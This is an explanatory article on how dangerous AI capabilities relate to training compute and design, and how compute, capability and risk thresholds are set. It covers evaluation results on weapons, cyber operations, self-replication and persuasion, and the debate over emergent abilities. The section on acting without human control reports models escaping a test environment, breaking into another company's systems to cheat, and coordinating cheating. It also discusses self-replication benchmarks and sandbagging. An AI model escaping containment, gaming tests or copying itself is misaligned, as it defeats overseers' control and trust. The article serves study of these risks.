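# Dangerous AI capabilities linked to model size and design, and how thresholds for them are set

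## What does it mean for a danger to depend on a model's size or design?

Dangerous capabilities are things an AI model can do that could contribute substantially to severe, large-scale harm, such as helping an untrained person make a biological weapon or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. Small or simple models lack many of these abilities or have them only weakly, while some larger or differently built models have them. Governments and AI companies that want to monitor these abilities can't examine every model closely because there are far too many, and they have to choose which to examine before anyone knows all that a model can do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that unexpected capabilities often come to light only after a developer has built and released a system.

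The usual way around this is to select models by a stand-in for danger. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argued that a first filter has to use a quantity people can measure easily and early in a model's life. Capability tests and user counts come too late. The amount of training computation is available early enough, because the developer roughly sets it in advance when choosing the model's size and the amount of training data. It is harder to say whether training computation is a good stand-in, partly because people use both "size" and "danger" to mean several different things.

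### Models, training and design

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a structure called the architecture. During training, a computer runs data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the outputs. For a language model, the data is mostly text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the basic task is to predict the next token. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained its largest model in that group, Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters. Meta first trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, a stage called pre-training. In the next stage, called post-training, Meta trained it further to follow instructions, use tools, and do better at coding and reasoning.

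Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). In Meta's largest standard configuration, 16,384 chips worked together, each performing about 400 trillion operations per second. At that rate, the model's total of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take 67 days of continuous training. Twice as many chips, each running at the same rate, would have halved the time but left the training compute unchanged.

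Design covers the choices that this number does not measure: the architecture, the training method, the selection of data, and the tools a developer gives the finished model, such as a web browser. Strictly speaking, the tools belong to the system around the model. Heim and Koessler use "model" for the parameters and source code, and "system" for everything beyond them. A scaffold is software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The same parameters can be used in a plain chat window or an elaborate scaffold.

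Some design choices matter little, while the choice of training data can matter much more. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) varied the ratio of a model's width to its depth by a factor of 40 while holding the number of parameters fixed, and the quality of the model's predictions barely changed. Within the Llama 3 family, scores on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, rise with size, from 32.8% for the model with 8 billion parameters to 46.7% for the one with 70 billion and 51.1% for the one with 405 billion. But Meta's researchers also tried ending the 8-billion model's pre-training with practice problems from GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic questions, and its performance on separate GSM8K questions improved by 24%. The same change barely helped the 405-billion model, which Meta attributed to the reasoning ability that model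 already had, though it may also have had less room to improve. On this narrow skill, the right data gave the small model part of the ability that the large one had gained through scale.

### Which size?

When people call a model large they may mean that it has many parameters, or that its training took a great deal of compute. A short formula connects the two:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from counting operations, as Kaplan and colleagues did. To process one token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Training then works backward through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, or 4N. Each token therefore takes about 6N operations, and D tokens take about 6ND. The formula leaves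 out some smaller terms, such as the computation that grows with the length of the passage a model processes at once. For Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure Meta reports.

Because N and D multiply, the same compute budget can train a big model on a little text or a small model on a lot. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute budget as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla did better across a wide range of tasks, so ranking the two by parameter count would have put the weaker model first. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Chinchilla averaged 67.5%, more than 7 points above Gopher.

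Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that gives the best predictions for a fixed training budget. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), developers now deliberately train small models far past that ratio, because a small model is cheap to run once trained. Qwen3-8B is an extreme case. *UberWeb* (2026) reports that it has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or 4,500 per parameter. GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, but training it took less than a fifth as much compute.

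| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute by 6ND (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Trinity Large | 400 billion (13 billion active) | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

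These are estimates. Hoffmann and colleagues put Gopher's total at 5.76 × 10²³, about 14% above what the formula gives. An error that large hardly matters when the models in the table differ by a factor of more than a hundred, but it could matter for a model very close to a legal limit.

Trinity Large has two parameter counts because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Many of the parameters in such a model sit in separate groups, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Mistral Large 4, a French model announced on October 6, 2026, works the same way. Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026) reports that the launch documentation listed 1.05 trillion parameters in total, with 49 billion active for each token. (A later page from Mistral (2026), dated November 5, lists 52 billion.) Mistral Large 4 therefore has 2.6 times as many parameters as Llama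 3.1 405B, but requires only about an eighth as many operations per training token.

For such models, N in the formula has to be the active parameter count, since idle parameters perform no operations. It is easy to use the total count by mistake, which can greatly inflate the estimate. Trinity Large has 13 billion active parameters, which gives 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 400 billion would give 4.1 × 10²⁵, about thirty times more, and wrongly place the model above the 10²⁵ threshold in European Union law.

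### What more compute buys

The best-established effect of a model's size is on how well it predicts text. Kaplan and colleagues measured the loss, a score of how badly a model predicts the next token, for models ranging from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion, and found that it falls along a smooth curve. With ample data, doubling the parameters cut the loss by 5%. Their fit for efficiently used compute implies that ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a fuller version, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and E is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no amount of training removes. Researchers call these curves scaling laws, but they are fits to experiments, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model whose slope can differ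 from one training regime to another. The loss is also an average over all the text in the test, so it does not show which tasks a model can now do. A drop of a few percent could mean slightly better guesses everywhere or a large gain on a few kinds of passage. Meta's researchers had to add a second step, from loss to test scores, before they could forecast how Llama 3.1 405B would do on a benchmark. Researchers also disagree about whether abilities arrive suddenly as models grow, as *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) proposed, or only seem to.

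### Capability, propensity and risk

Even if a larger model can do something dangerous, the expected harm also depends on what the model tends to do and on the world it is released into. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a coding model, defines capabilities as the tasks a model can complete and propensities as the behaviors it may exhibit while completing them. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes "competence", which is having an ability, from "performance", which is displaying it successfully. A model that fails a test may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the prompt or tools that bring it out. A poor score is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than a good score is that it has one.

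*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) separates tests of what a model can do from tests of whether it is inclined to use its abilities for harm (alignment evaluations). How much each kind of test matters depends on the danger. When a criminal uses a model to write malicious code, the criminal supplies the intention, and the model only has to be able and willing to comply. The model's own tendencies matter far more when the danger is that it will act against its operators unprompted.

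Some evidence suggests that a model's propensity for unsafe behavior does not simply follow its capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) scored models on their tendency toward unsafe choices in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and self-proliferation, and compared the results with each model's rating on LMArena, a measure of general language ability. The correlation between ability and safety was about 0.10, which accounts for roughly 1% of the variation. This is a good reason not to infer a model's tendencies from its general ability. It is weaker evidence about what happens when a single developer scales up a single design, because models from different companies also differ in their safety training, which could hide an effect of scale. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* claims that unsafe propensities tend to emerge unpredictably as models scale.

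*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) follows international standards in defining risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Risk depends on many things that testing a model can't reveal, such as how many people want to cause harm, what safeguards stand in their way and how well institutions cope with an attack. Two companies could create very different risks with the same model if one offered it to anybody and the other only to vetted laboratories. Ordinary failures also do more damage in more capable models because, as Heim and Koessler point out, people use these models more widely and rely on them more heavily.

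### From a policy proposal to three kinds of threshold

Much of this entered policy debate through *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a white paper by 24 authors, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It proposed special rules for highly capable general models that "could" have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The paper deliberately used "could" rather than "do", arguing that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go unnoticed, so many precautions have to apply before anyone knows whether a model has them. As an initial way to find such models, it suggested looking at those trained with a very large amount of compute, perhaps more than any earlier model, and a footnote gave 10²⁶ FLOP as an amount that would qualify.

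They wrote that their definition was not precise enough for a regulator to use, and that its scope should later include features other than compute, because good data and new algorithms can also produce a leading model. They also left out narrow models, which they thought more targeted rules would suit better. One of their examples was a drug-discovery system that identified more than 40,000 candidate molecules when researchers set it to look for poisons. This example is hard to reconcile with equating danger with scale, since the danger came from what the researchers had asked the system to look for.

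Koessler and colleagues later proposed using compute thresholds only as an initial filter, to decide which models deserve a closer look. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which extra duties or checks apply. They would base decisions about safeguards on capability thresholds, which are levels of tested ability at which a developer or regulator requires specified protections. Test results are a better guide to risk than compute is, and they are easier to obtain than an estimate of the risk itself.

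A risk threshold directly limits how likely and how severe harm may be. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a rule that the chance of cybercriminals using a system to cause a certain amount of damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. Other industries already use risk thresholds. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

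Nobody can yet estimate AI risk confidently enough to rely only on a limit on estimated risk. Koessler and colleagues also worry that such a limit would reward companies for producing low estimates. But a company that sets its limit in advance will find it harder to justify accepting whatever risk its finished model carries. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend a compromise. A company first decides how much risk it would accept, then maps how a model could lead to harm and works out at what level of ability, given particular safeguards, the risk would exceed that limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company then bases day-to-day decisions mainly on capability tests.

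This approach still depends on training compute to decide which models get tested. Heim and Koessler accept that this filter will make mistakes, since some models trained with a lot of compute pose little concern and some trained with little compute could pose a serious risk. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do unnecessary testing, but a dangerous model below it may never get the tests that would have exposed the danger.

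## Which dangerous capabilities are at issue, and which have been observed?

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* lists nine dangerous capabilities: breaking into computer systems, deceiving people, persuading or manipulating them, planning political strategy, helping someone acquire weapons, carrying out long and complicated plans, building new AI systems, situational awareness, and self-proliferation. Situational awareness includes being able to tell a test from real use. Self-proliferation means escaping the developer's control and running copies elsewhere.

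The paper covers harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It predicts that the most dangerous cases will combine several of these abilities. A model doesn't need every ability itself, since a user can supply some of them or hire other people who can.

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed a shorter list for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute. A tripwire is a capability threshold that should delay a model until strong protections are in place. Karnofsky looked for abilities with a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. The damage also had to remain high after people had time to respond. Fraud is a doubtful candidate because banks would probably improve their detection after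 the first incidents. Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to the president of Anthropic, an AI company that has adopted commitments of this kind.

The two lists fit roughly into five groups:

| Group | Abilities in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* | Tripwires proposed by Karnofsky |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Gaining access to weapons or helping to build them | Guiding a non-expert to a catastrophic weapon; raising a moderately resourced state program to the level of top experts |
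| Cyber operations | Finding and exploiting weaknesses, evading detection | Raising a moderately resourced state to the level of the top intelligence services; greatly speeding up the discovery of valuable vulnerabilities |
| Acting or spreading without human control | Self-proliferation, long-horizon planning, situational awareness, deception | None, though he suggests planning, coordination and evasion of oversight as possible additions |
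| AI research | Building AI systems or speeding up the people who do | Doing all the work of a top company's research teams at similar cost, or dramatically accelerating progress by other means |
| Persuasion | Persuasion, manipulation, political strategy | Dramatically increasing what professional persuasion achieves per dollar |

Some abilities belong in more than one row. Deception, for example, would help a model run a scam for a criminal or hide its actions from its operators.

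### The same ability in different hands

Several of the tripwires name a user, such as a non-expert or a state with moderate resources, because the same help is worth more to some users than to others. Carter Musheno, an intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), bases his account of dangerous capabilities on this point in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (CSIS, 2026). In his account, an impressive skill becomes dangerous only when it weakens a constraint that keeps an actor from causing a specific harm.

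Musheno compares the harm to a gate and the actor's resources to a ladder whose rungs are expertise, money, equipment, materials and access. A model can add some of the missing rungs. A novice who gets a good explanation of uranium enrichment from a model still has no centrifuges or uranium. A state that has nuclear scientists and civilian reactors is much closer to a weapon, and technical help from a model might let it go further or hide the work better.

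This suggests that a model helps actors most when they lack only what it can supply. The strongest intelligence services already employ expert hackers and may gain little from its advice. A smaller state with staff and computers but few top specialists could gain a lot. A novice who also lacks a laboratory may gain little from advice on biology, but there are far more novices than states, so even a small rise in each one's chance of success could matter. Training compute is the same whoever uses the model, so it doesn't measure these differences.

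Establishing what models can now do is easier than establishing why they can do it. Most published results compare a newer model with an older one. The newer model may be larger, but its developer has often also changed the data, post-training and tools, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from size.

### Biological and chemical weapons

If a model could advise a novice as well as a human expert can, many more people could make a biological or chemical weapon. Few people have the necessary expertise today, as Karnofsky notes, and very few of them want to use it this way. He illustrates the possible damage with COVID-19, which cost the world trillions of dollars in lost output. An attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, and restrictions on buying synthetic DNA could stop some attempts however capable the model is.

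Lack of knowledge no longer holds models back. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested more than 30 leading systems since 2023. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes a private set of more than 280 open-ended biology questions. Experts, meaning people with doctorates or similar experience, averaged 38% on them. Models first beat the experts in early 2024, and the best later scored up to 60% higher than the experts, which would be about 61%. On questions about failed laboratory experiments, the best models scored almost 90% higher than the experts.

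AISI also measured uplift, which is how much more people can achieve with a model than without it. Non-experts who used a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who used only the internet. A written protocol is far from a finished weapon, and CSIS cites a 153-person laboratory trial in which mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether people completed the practical work. AISI reports that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks when they had a model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. But the most motivated participants may have consulted the model more and also worked more carefully.

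This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of model size, because AISI's test scores track the best model available at each date and the protocol study compares people with and without a model. Some evidence suggests that design matters. With search and other tools, models could find the DNA sequences needed for a laboratory design, although they often failed to join them in the right order. Expert teams have also used specialized genome models to design working viruses that infect bacteria.

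### Cyber operations

A capable enough model could let a moderately resourced state attack power and water systems on a scale that now requires a top intelligence service. It could also find valuable software weaknesses faster than anyone can fix them. An attacker needs less beyond the model than someone making a physical weapon does, because both the work and the target are digital. The attacker still needs a way to reach the target, enough computing power, and defenders who don't react in time.

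Karnofsky thought the case for enormous damage was probably weaker for cyberattacks than for some of his other tripwires. One estimate put the damage from the 2017 NotPetya attack at $10 billion, and many years pass without anything comparable. Defenders can use the same abilities. CSIS reports that AI systems in a competition run by DARPA, the American military research agency, found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software and produced 11 patches.

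The evidence of ability is strongest for cyber operations. AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 this Anthropic model became the first to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. AISI had given the models access to the network, nobody was defending it, and AISI did not penalize the models for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself.

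In May, AISI tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a simulated network that no model had previously completed, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, an increase from three successes to six could easily be chance, though the Cooling Tower result also suggests greater capability.

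AISI took the newer results to show that a model's abilities can jump between checkpoints without a new release. Checkpoints of one model normally have the same number of parameters. If the improvement is real, it probably came from more training or some other change that the parameter count would not have reflected. AISI doesn't say what Anthropic changed, so it's unclear whether training compute would have reflected the improvement.

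Skeptics doubt that scores like these indicate large real-world effects. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* recounts one of their arguments, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and was released without causing a catastrophe. This is a reason not to treat a high score as a prediction of disaster, but it doesn't show that the ability is harmless. Safeguards may have stopped some attackers, and others may not have learned to use the model well.

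AISI has since moved to harder tests. On December 1, 2026, it published results from Zero Energy, a simulated research company with much stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median run as 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a shorter time for GPT-6.2 Astra, just over five hours, which may refer to a single fast run.

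The models received only an objective. They designed experiments to test their hypotheses about the defenses and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations. AISI called the results a lower bound on the models' abilities because a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a human guide might improve performance.

Help Net Security lists several other features of the test that made the attack easier than it would be against a real company. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and one of the usual Windows protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. AISI had also misconfigured a router, which gave the models a better starting position than intended. The results are strong evidence of skill, but they don't show how the models would do against an alert security team. Peter Haigh of the UK's National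 Cyber Security Centre gave much the same warning in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, though he added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

The Zero Energy comparison is again between older and newer models, which may differ in size, training and much else. AISI isolated one part of design, the scaffold, in an earlier experiment described in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It kept the model the same and spent two weeks improving the scaffold, including the instructions and tools. The success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. To reach a 25% success rate, the new scaffold needed only about 13% as many tokens as the old one.

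### Acting and spreading without human control

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its cyber tests had escaped their isolated test environment, gained access to the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. OpenAI had not asked them to attack Hugging Face. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, there had been warning signs weeks earlier, when models in training used shared infrastructure to coordinate cheating on tasks that were accidentally impossible. OpenAI fixed the immediate weaknesses and resumed training, but within days the models had recreated their means of communicating.

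The models in these cases acted without a malicious user. A model that could also copy itself onto outside machines might keep running after its developer tried to shut it down. To keep running for long, it would need its own parameters, money or computing power, and enough skill to avoid detection. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* describes a hypothetical model that earns money online and spends it on cloud computing to run more copies of itself.

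AISI tests these abilities separately in a benchmark called RepliBench. The tasks cover obtaining a model's parameters, obtaining money or computing power, installing a copy on new machines, and keeping that copy running. One task is to buy computing power from a cloud provider. AISI found that the best model from early 2023 had a success rate under 5% on 11 of the 20 tasks. By the summer of 2025, two models had passed 60% on these tasks.

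That is a large improvement, but AISI thought these models unlikely to succeed at self-replication in the real world. The tasks are simplified, and the models did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power. They struggled to install copies and keep them running. A model would also have to complete all the stages in order without anyone noticing. If it had an independent 60% chance of completing each of four stages, its chance of completing all four would be 0.6⁴, or about 13%. That figure would be higher if the model could retry and lower if it did worse at the later stages.

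In the same period, AISI found no evidence that models spontaneously tried to replicate themselves. It also searched more than 2,700 test transcripts for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test to hide an ability. It found no model reasoning openly about sandbagging, although in a few cases models noticed that they were in a test and acted differently. The later Hugging Face incident is better evidence than a simplified task that models will sometimes leave a test environment without being told to. But the CSIS account describes an escape and a break-in, not a model copying its own parameters. The RepliBench scores compare the best models at different dates.

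### AI research

Most of the expertise behind new AI systems belongs to small teams, and Karnofsky estimated in 2024 that the top ones had no more than a few hundred researchers and engineers each. If a model could do their work, a company could run enough copies to match hundreds of thousands of additional researchers and engineers. Progress might then speed up greatly, and new dangers in the other four groups could arrive before anyone had prepared protections. A lead of a few months could also become a large military or economic advantage.

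Besides the model, an actor would mainly need computing power to run the copies and their experiments. A lone criminal is unlikely to have enough. The actors who matter most here are the developers themselves and any state able to steal a model's parameters, which is why Karnofsky puts so much emphasis on securing the parameters.

Karnofsky suggests two ways to measure a model's ability to speed up AI research. Testers can give models tasks taken from the daily work of AI researchers, although important research may take months to show results and use a lot of computing power. Or developers can watch whether AI as a whole is improving faster than it did in 2022–2024. The second method would also detect a model that speeds up research without working as a human researcher does. But progress could also speed up for other reasons, such as companies buying more chips.

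AISI's software engineering tests are relevant to the first method. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, on tasks that would take a human expert at least an hour, the best models succeeded less than 5% of the time in late 2023 and more than 40% of the time by mid-2025. These tasks were well specified, whereas research also requires choosing a question worth asking and judging whether a surprising result is a discovery or a mistake.

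The Zero Energy runs come closer to research, since the models formed hypotheses and tested them. But the models had a clear goal and could quickly tell whether an attempt had worked, and many research questions offer neither advantage. So the evidence shows rapid improvement in some of the skills that AI research requires, which falls well short of the tripwire of doing all of a research team's work.

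AISI's software results are again mostly a comparison of models by date, but design accounts for part of the progress. On SWE-bench, a set of software engineering problems, the best scaffolds had their largest advantage over minimal ones in late 2024, when they raised the average success rate by almost 40%.

### Persuasion

A model that persuades people cheaply and well could affect elections. Karnofsky points out that a ban on political persuasion might give an advantage to people willing to break it, while open access would make it easier to turn money into political power. At the extreme, a model might persuade its developer's own staff to remove its restrictions. But anyone who wants to persuade the public still has to reach people on platforms that may block the attempt, and hold their attention long enough for an argument to work.

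*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models against skilled people in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a model or a human persuader, then rated their agreement again. The researchers assigned partners at random and didn't tell participants whether theirs was human or AI. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics.

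The human persuaders included 132 ordinary online workers, 87 of the best performers from a persuasion tournament, 19 professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, and the researchers paid them to prepare, with prizes of up to £1,000. The models changed people's ratings more than any of these groups did, by 8.2 percentage points more than the ordinary workers, 5.6 more than the tournament performers, 5.9 more than the canvassers and 4.6 more than the debaters.

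Much of this advantage seems to come from how much a model can write. The models averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to roughly human length and speed, the models' lead over debaters who had received extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero. The number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted its effect, and was a better predictor than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also bad at recognizing false claims.

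In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave an average of 21.3 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to professional canvassers gave 6.6 pence more. Karnofsky's tripwire concerns persuasion per dollar, which the researchers didn't measure directly. But they paid the canvassers £140 an hour, so ten minutes of a canvasser's time cost about £23, and a model would almost certainly be far cheaper.

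The effects on opinion had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. They also found no lasting difference in donations. The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to talk with a stranger, and giving away part of a £1 bonus is much easier than changing a vote. The study is good evidence that models can out-persuade experts in a single text conversation. It is much less certain how much models could change an election, which would depend on how many people they reached and how often.

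Hackenburg and colleagues pooled six models from four companies, so their main results compare AI with people and don't isolate size. The experiment with shorter, slower messages changes how a model communicates, not its size. The best direct evidence on scale is in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI applied the same post-training to open-source models trained with different amounts of compute, and persuasiveness rose with compute. The models may still have differed in their original data or architecture, but this comparison isolates scale much better than comparing a new commercial model with an old one. AISI also found that post-training increased persuasiveness more than extra size did, and that small open-source models trained specifically to persuade could rival larger and more expensive ones.

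## Do new capabilities appear suddenly as models grow?

If a dangerous ability grows steadily with training compute, testers can follow it from one model to the next and prepare. But tests on smaller models give no warning if the ability stays near zero for several generations and then leaps. In 2022, two groups of researchers argued that some abilities leap in this way. Much of the debate since has been about whether the leaps were real or came from how people scored the tests.

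### The claim of 2022

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that a language model's loss falls smoothly as developers add compute, data and parameters, but its performance on a particular task can stay flat for a long time and then rise sharply. One of their examples was three-digit addition by GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in several sizes. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got the sum right less than 1% of the time, while the 13-billion version got it right 8% of the time and the 175-billion version 80%. Ganguli and colleagues compared the loss, which is an average, to a season's average weather, which is easier to predict than the weather on a given day.

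Addition is harmless, but Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic worried that harmful abilities might follow the same pattern. A large model could then have an ability that no small model has, and experiments on small models would do little to predict it. People can also ask a language model about anything, so a developer might release a model without knowing about an ability that nobody had thought to test.

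Later that year Jason Wei of Google and his colleagues named the pattern in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They argued that nobody can therefore predict such an ability just by extending the trend from smaller models.

Wei and colleagues plotted test scores that others had published against training compute, with each point representing a separate model. In the graphs they called emergent, scores stay at the level of random guessing until some amount of compute and then rise well above it. On a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 rose above that level at about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, with 13 billion parameters. LaMDA, a Google model, did so at about 10²³ FLOP, with 68 billion parameters.

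Models needed far more compute to beat chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a model understands how a word is being used. Even the largest versions of GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suspected its architecture or training objective and suggested trying a different design. Google's PaLM then beat chance at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, with 540 billion parameters and without the major design changes they had suggested. GPT-3's failure had therefore been weak evidence about what the same kind of model could do with more compute.

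The idea caught on quickly. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the concept across several sciences, notes that Wei and colleagues listed 137 emergent abilities. They didn't claim that each ability must appear at a fixed scale, and thought better data could lower the scale needed. They also suspected that the scoring might be hiding gradual progress. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, small models already assigned higher probability to the correct answers while their scores had barely changed.

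### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, developed this suspicion into a mathematical argument. Suppose that the loss on each token falls smoothly as models grow, as scaling laws describe. The probability p that a model gets one token right is then e^(−loss), which rises smoothly too. Now suppose that a correct answer is L tokens long and the test gives a point only when every token is right. If mistakes are independent of one another, then

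accuracy ≈ p^L

If a model gets each of an answer's L tokens right with probability p, its chance of getting the whole answer right is about p^L. That chance stays close to zero while p is low, then rises steeply as p approaches 1. But the average number of wrong tokens, about L(1 − p), falls in a straight line as p rises.

The same arithmetic applies to any task made of steps that must all succeed. Here is what happens with ten independent steps:

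| Chance of success at each step | Average number of successful steps, if all are attempted | Chance that all ten succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

Suppose each row is a newer model. Someone who counted only finished tasks would see almost nothing from the 50% model, then a startling jump from 11% to 60% between the 80% and 95% models. Counting steps instead would show the biggest improvement earlier, between the 50% and 80% models, when the number of finished tasks was still low.

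Small tests make capabilities seem to appear more suddenly than they do. A model that completes one task in a thousand will score zero on a 100-task test about nine times out of ten, so on a graph it will appear to have no ability. Gaps between model sizes can do the same. In March 2023, OpenAI offered four sizes of GPT-3 with none between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so even steady improvement across that range would have looked like a single jump.

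Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on GPT-3 models by having them multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When only exact answers counted, scores on problems with four- or five-digit answers jumped sharply as model size increased. When the researchers rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to correct an answer, performance improved smoothly. They also generated more test problems and found that even the smallest model scored above chance on exact answers, but its accuracy was too low for a short test to detect.

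Most of the other models with claimed emergent abilities were not open to the public, so the researchers looked at how people had scored them. If a model had gained an ability suddenly, the jump ought to show up under most reasonable scoring rules. Of the 39 rules used in BIG-Bench, at most 5 showed signs of a jump. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had labeled by hand, more than 92% appeared under just two rules, exact string match and multiple choice grade. The second gives a model 1 if it puts the most probability on the right option and 0 otherwise. The 92% figure is suggestive, but these two rules are obvious ways to mark a test, and popular rules will turn up in more findings of every kind.

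Wei and colleagues had argued that harsh marking of long answers couldn't fully explain the sudden jumps in scores, since scores also jumped on multiple choice tests. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple choice grading can also produce jumps. The probability a model gives the right option can rise gradually while the grade stays at 0, and the grade changes to 1 only when that option becomes the most probable. When they rescored LaMDA's answers with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the truth, the jumps disappeared.

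Researchers have also created jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, an ability seemed to appear suddenly. A scoring rule can therefore produce a jump by itself, though the experiment can't show that every reported jump came about that way.

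Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that some reported emergent abilities seem to be products of the analysis, but that they were not claiming language models cannot have such abilities. An article from Stanford HAI, their university's AI institute, went further and suggested that people could perhaps stop worrying about large models with unpredictable abilities. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work had fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

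### When only complete success counts

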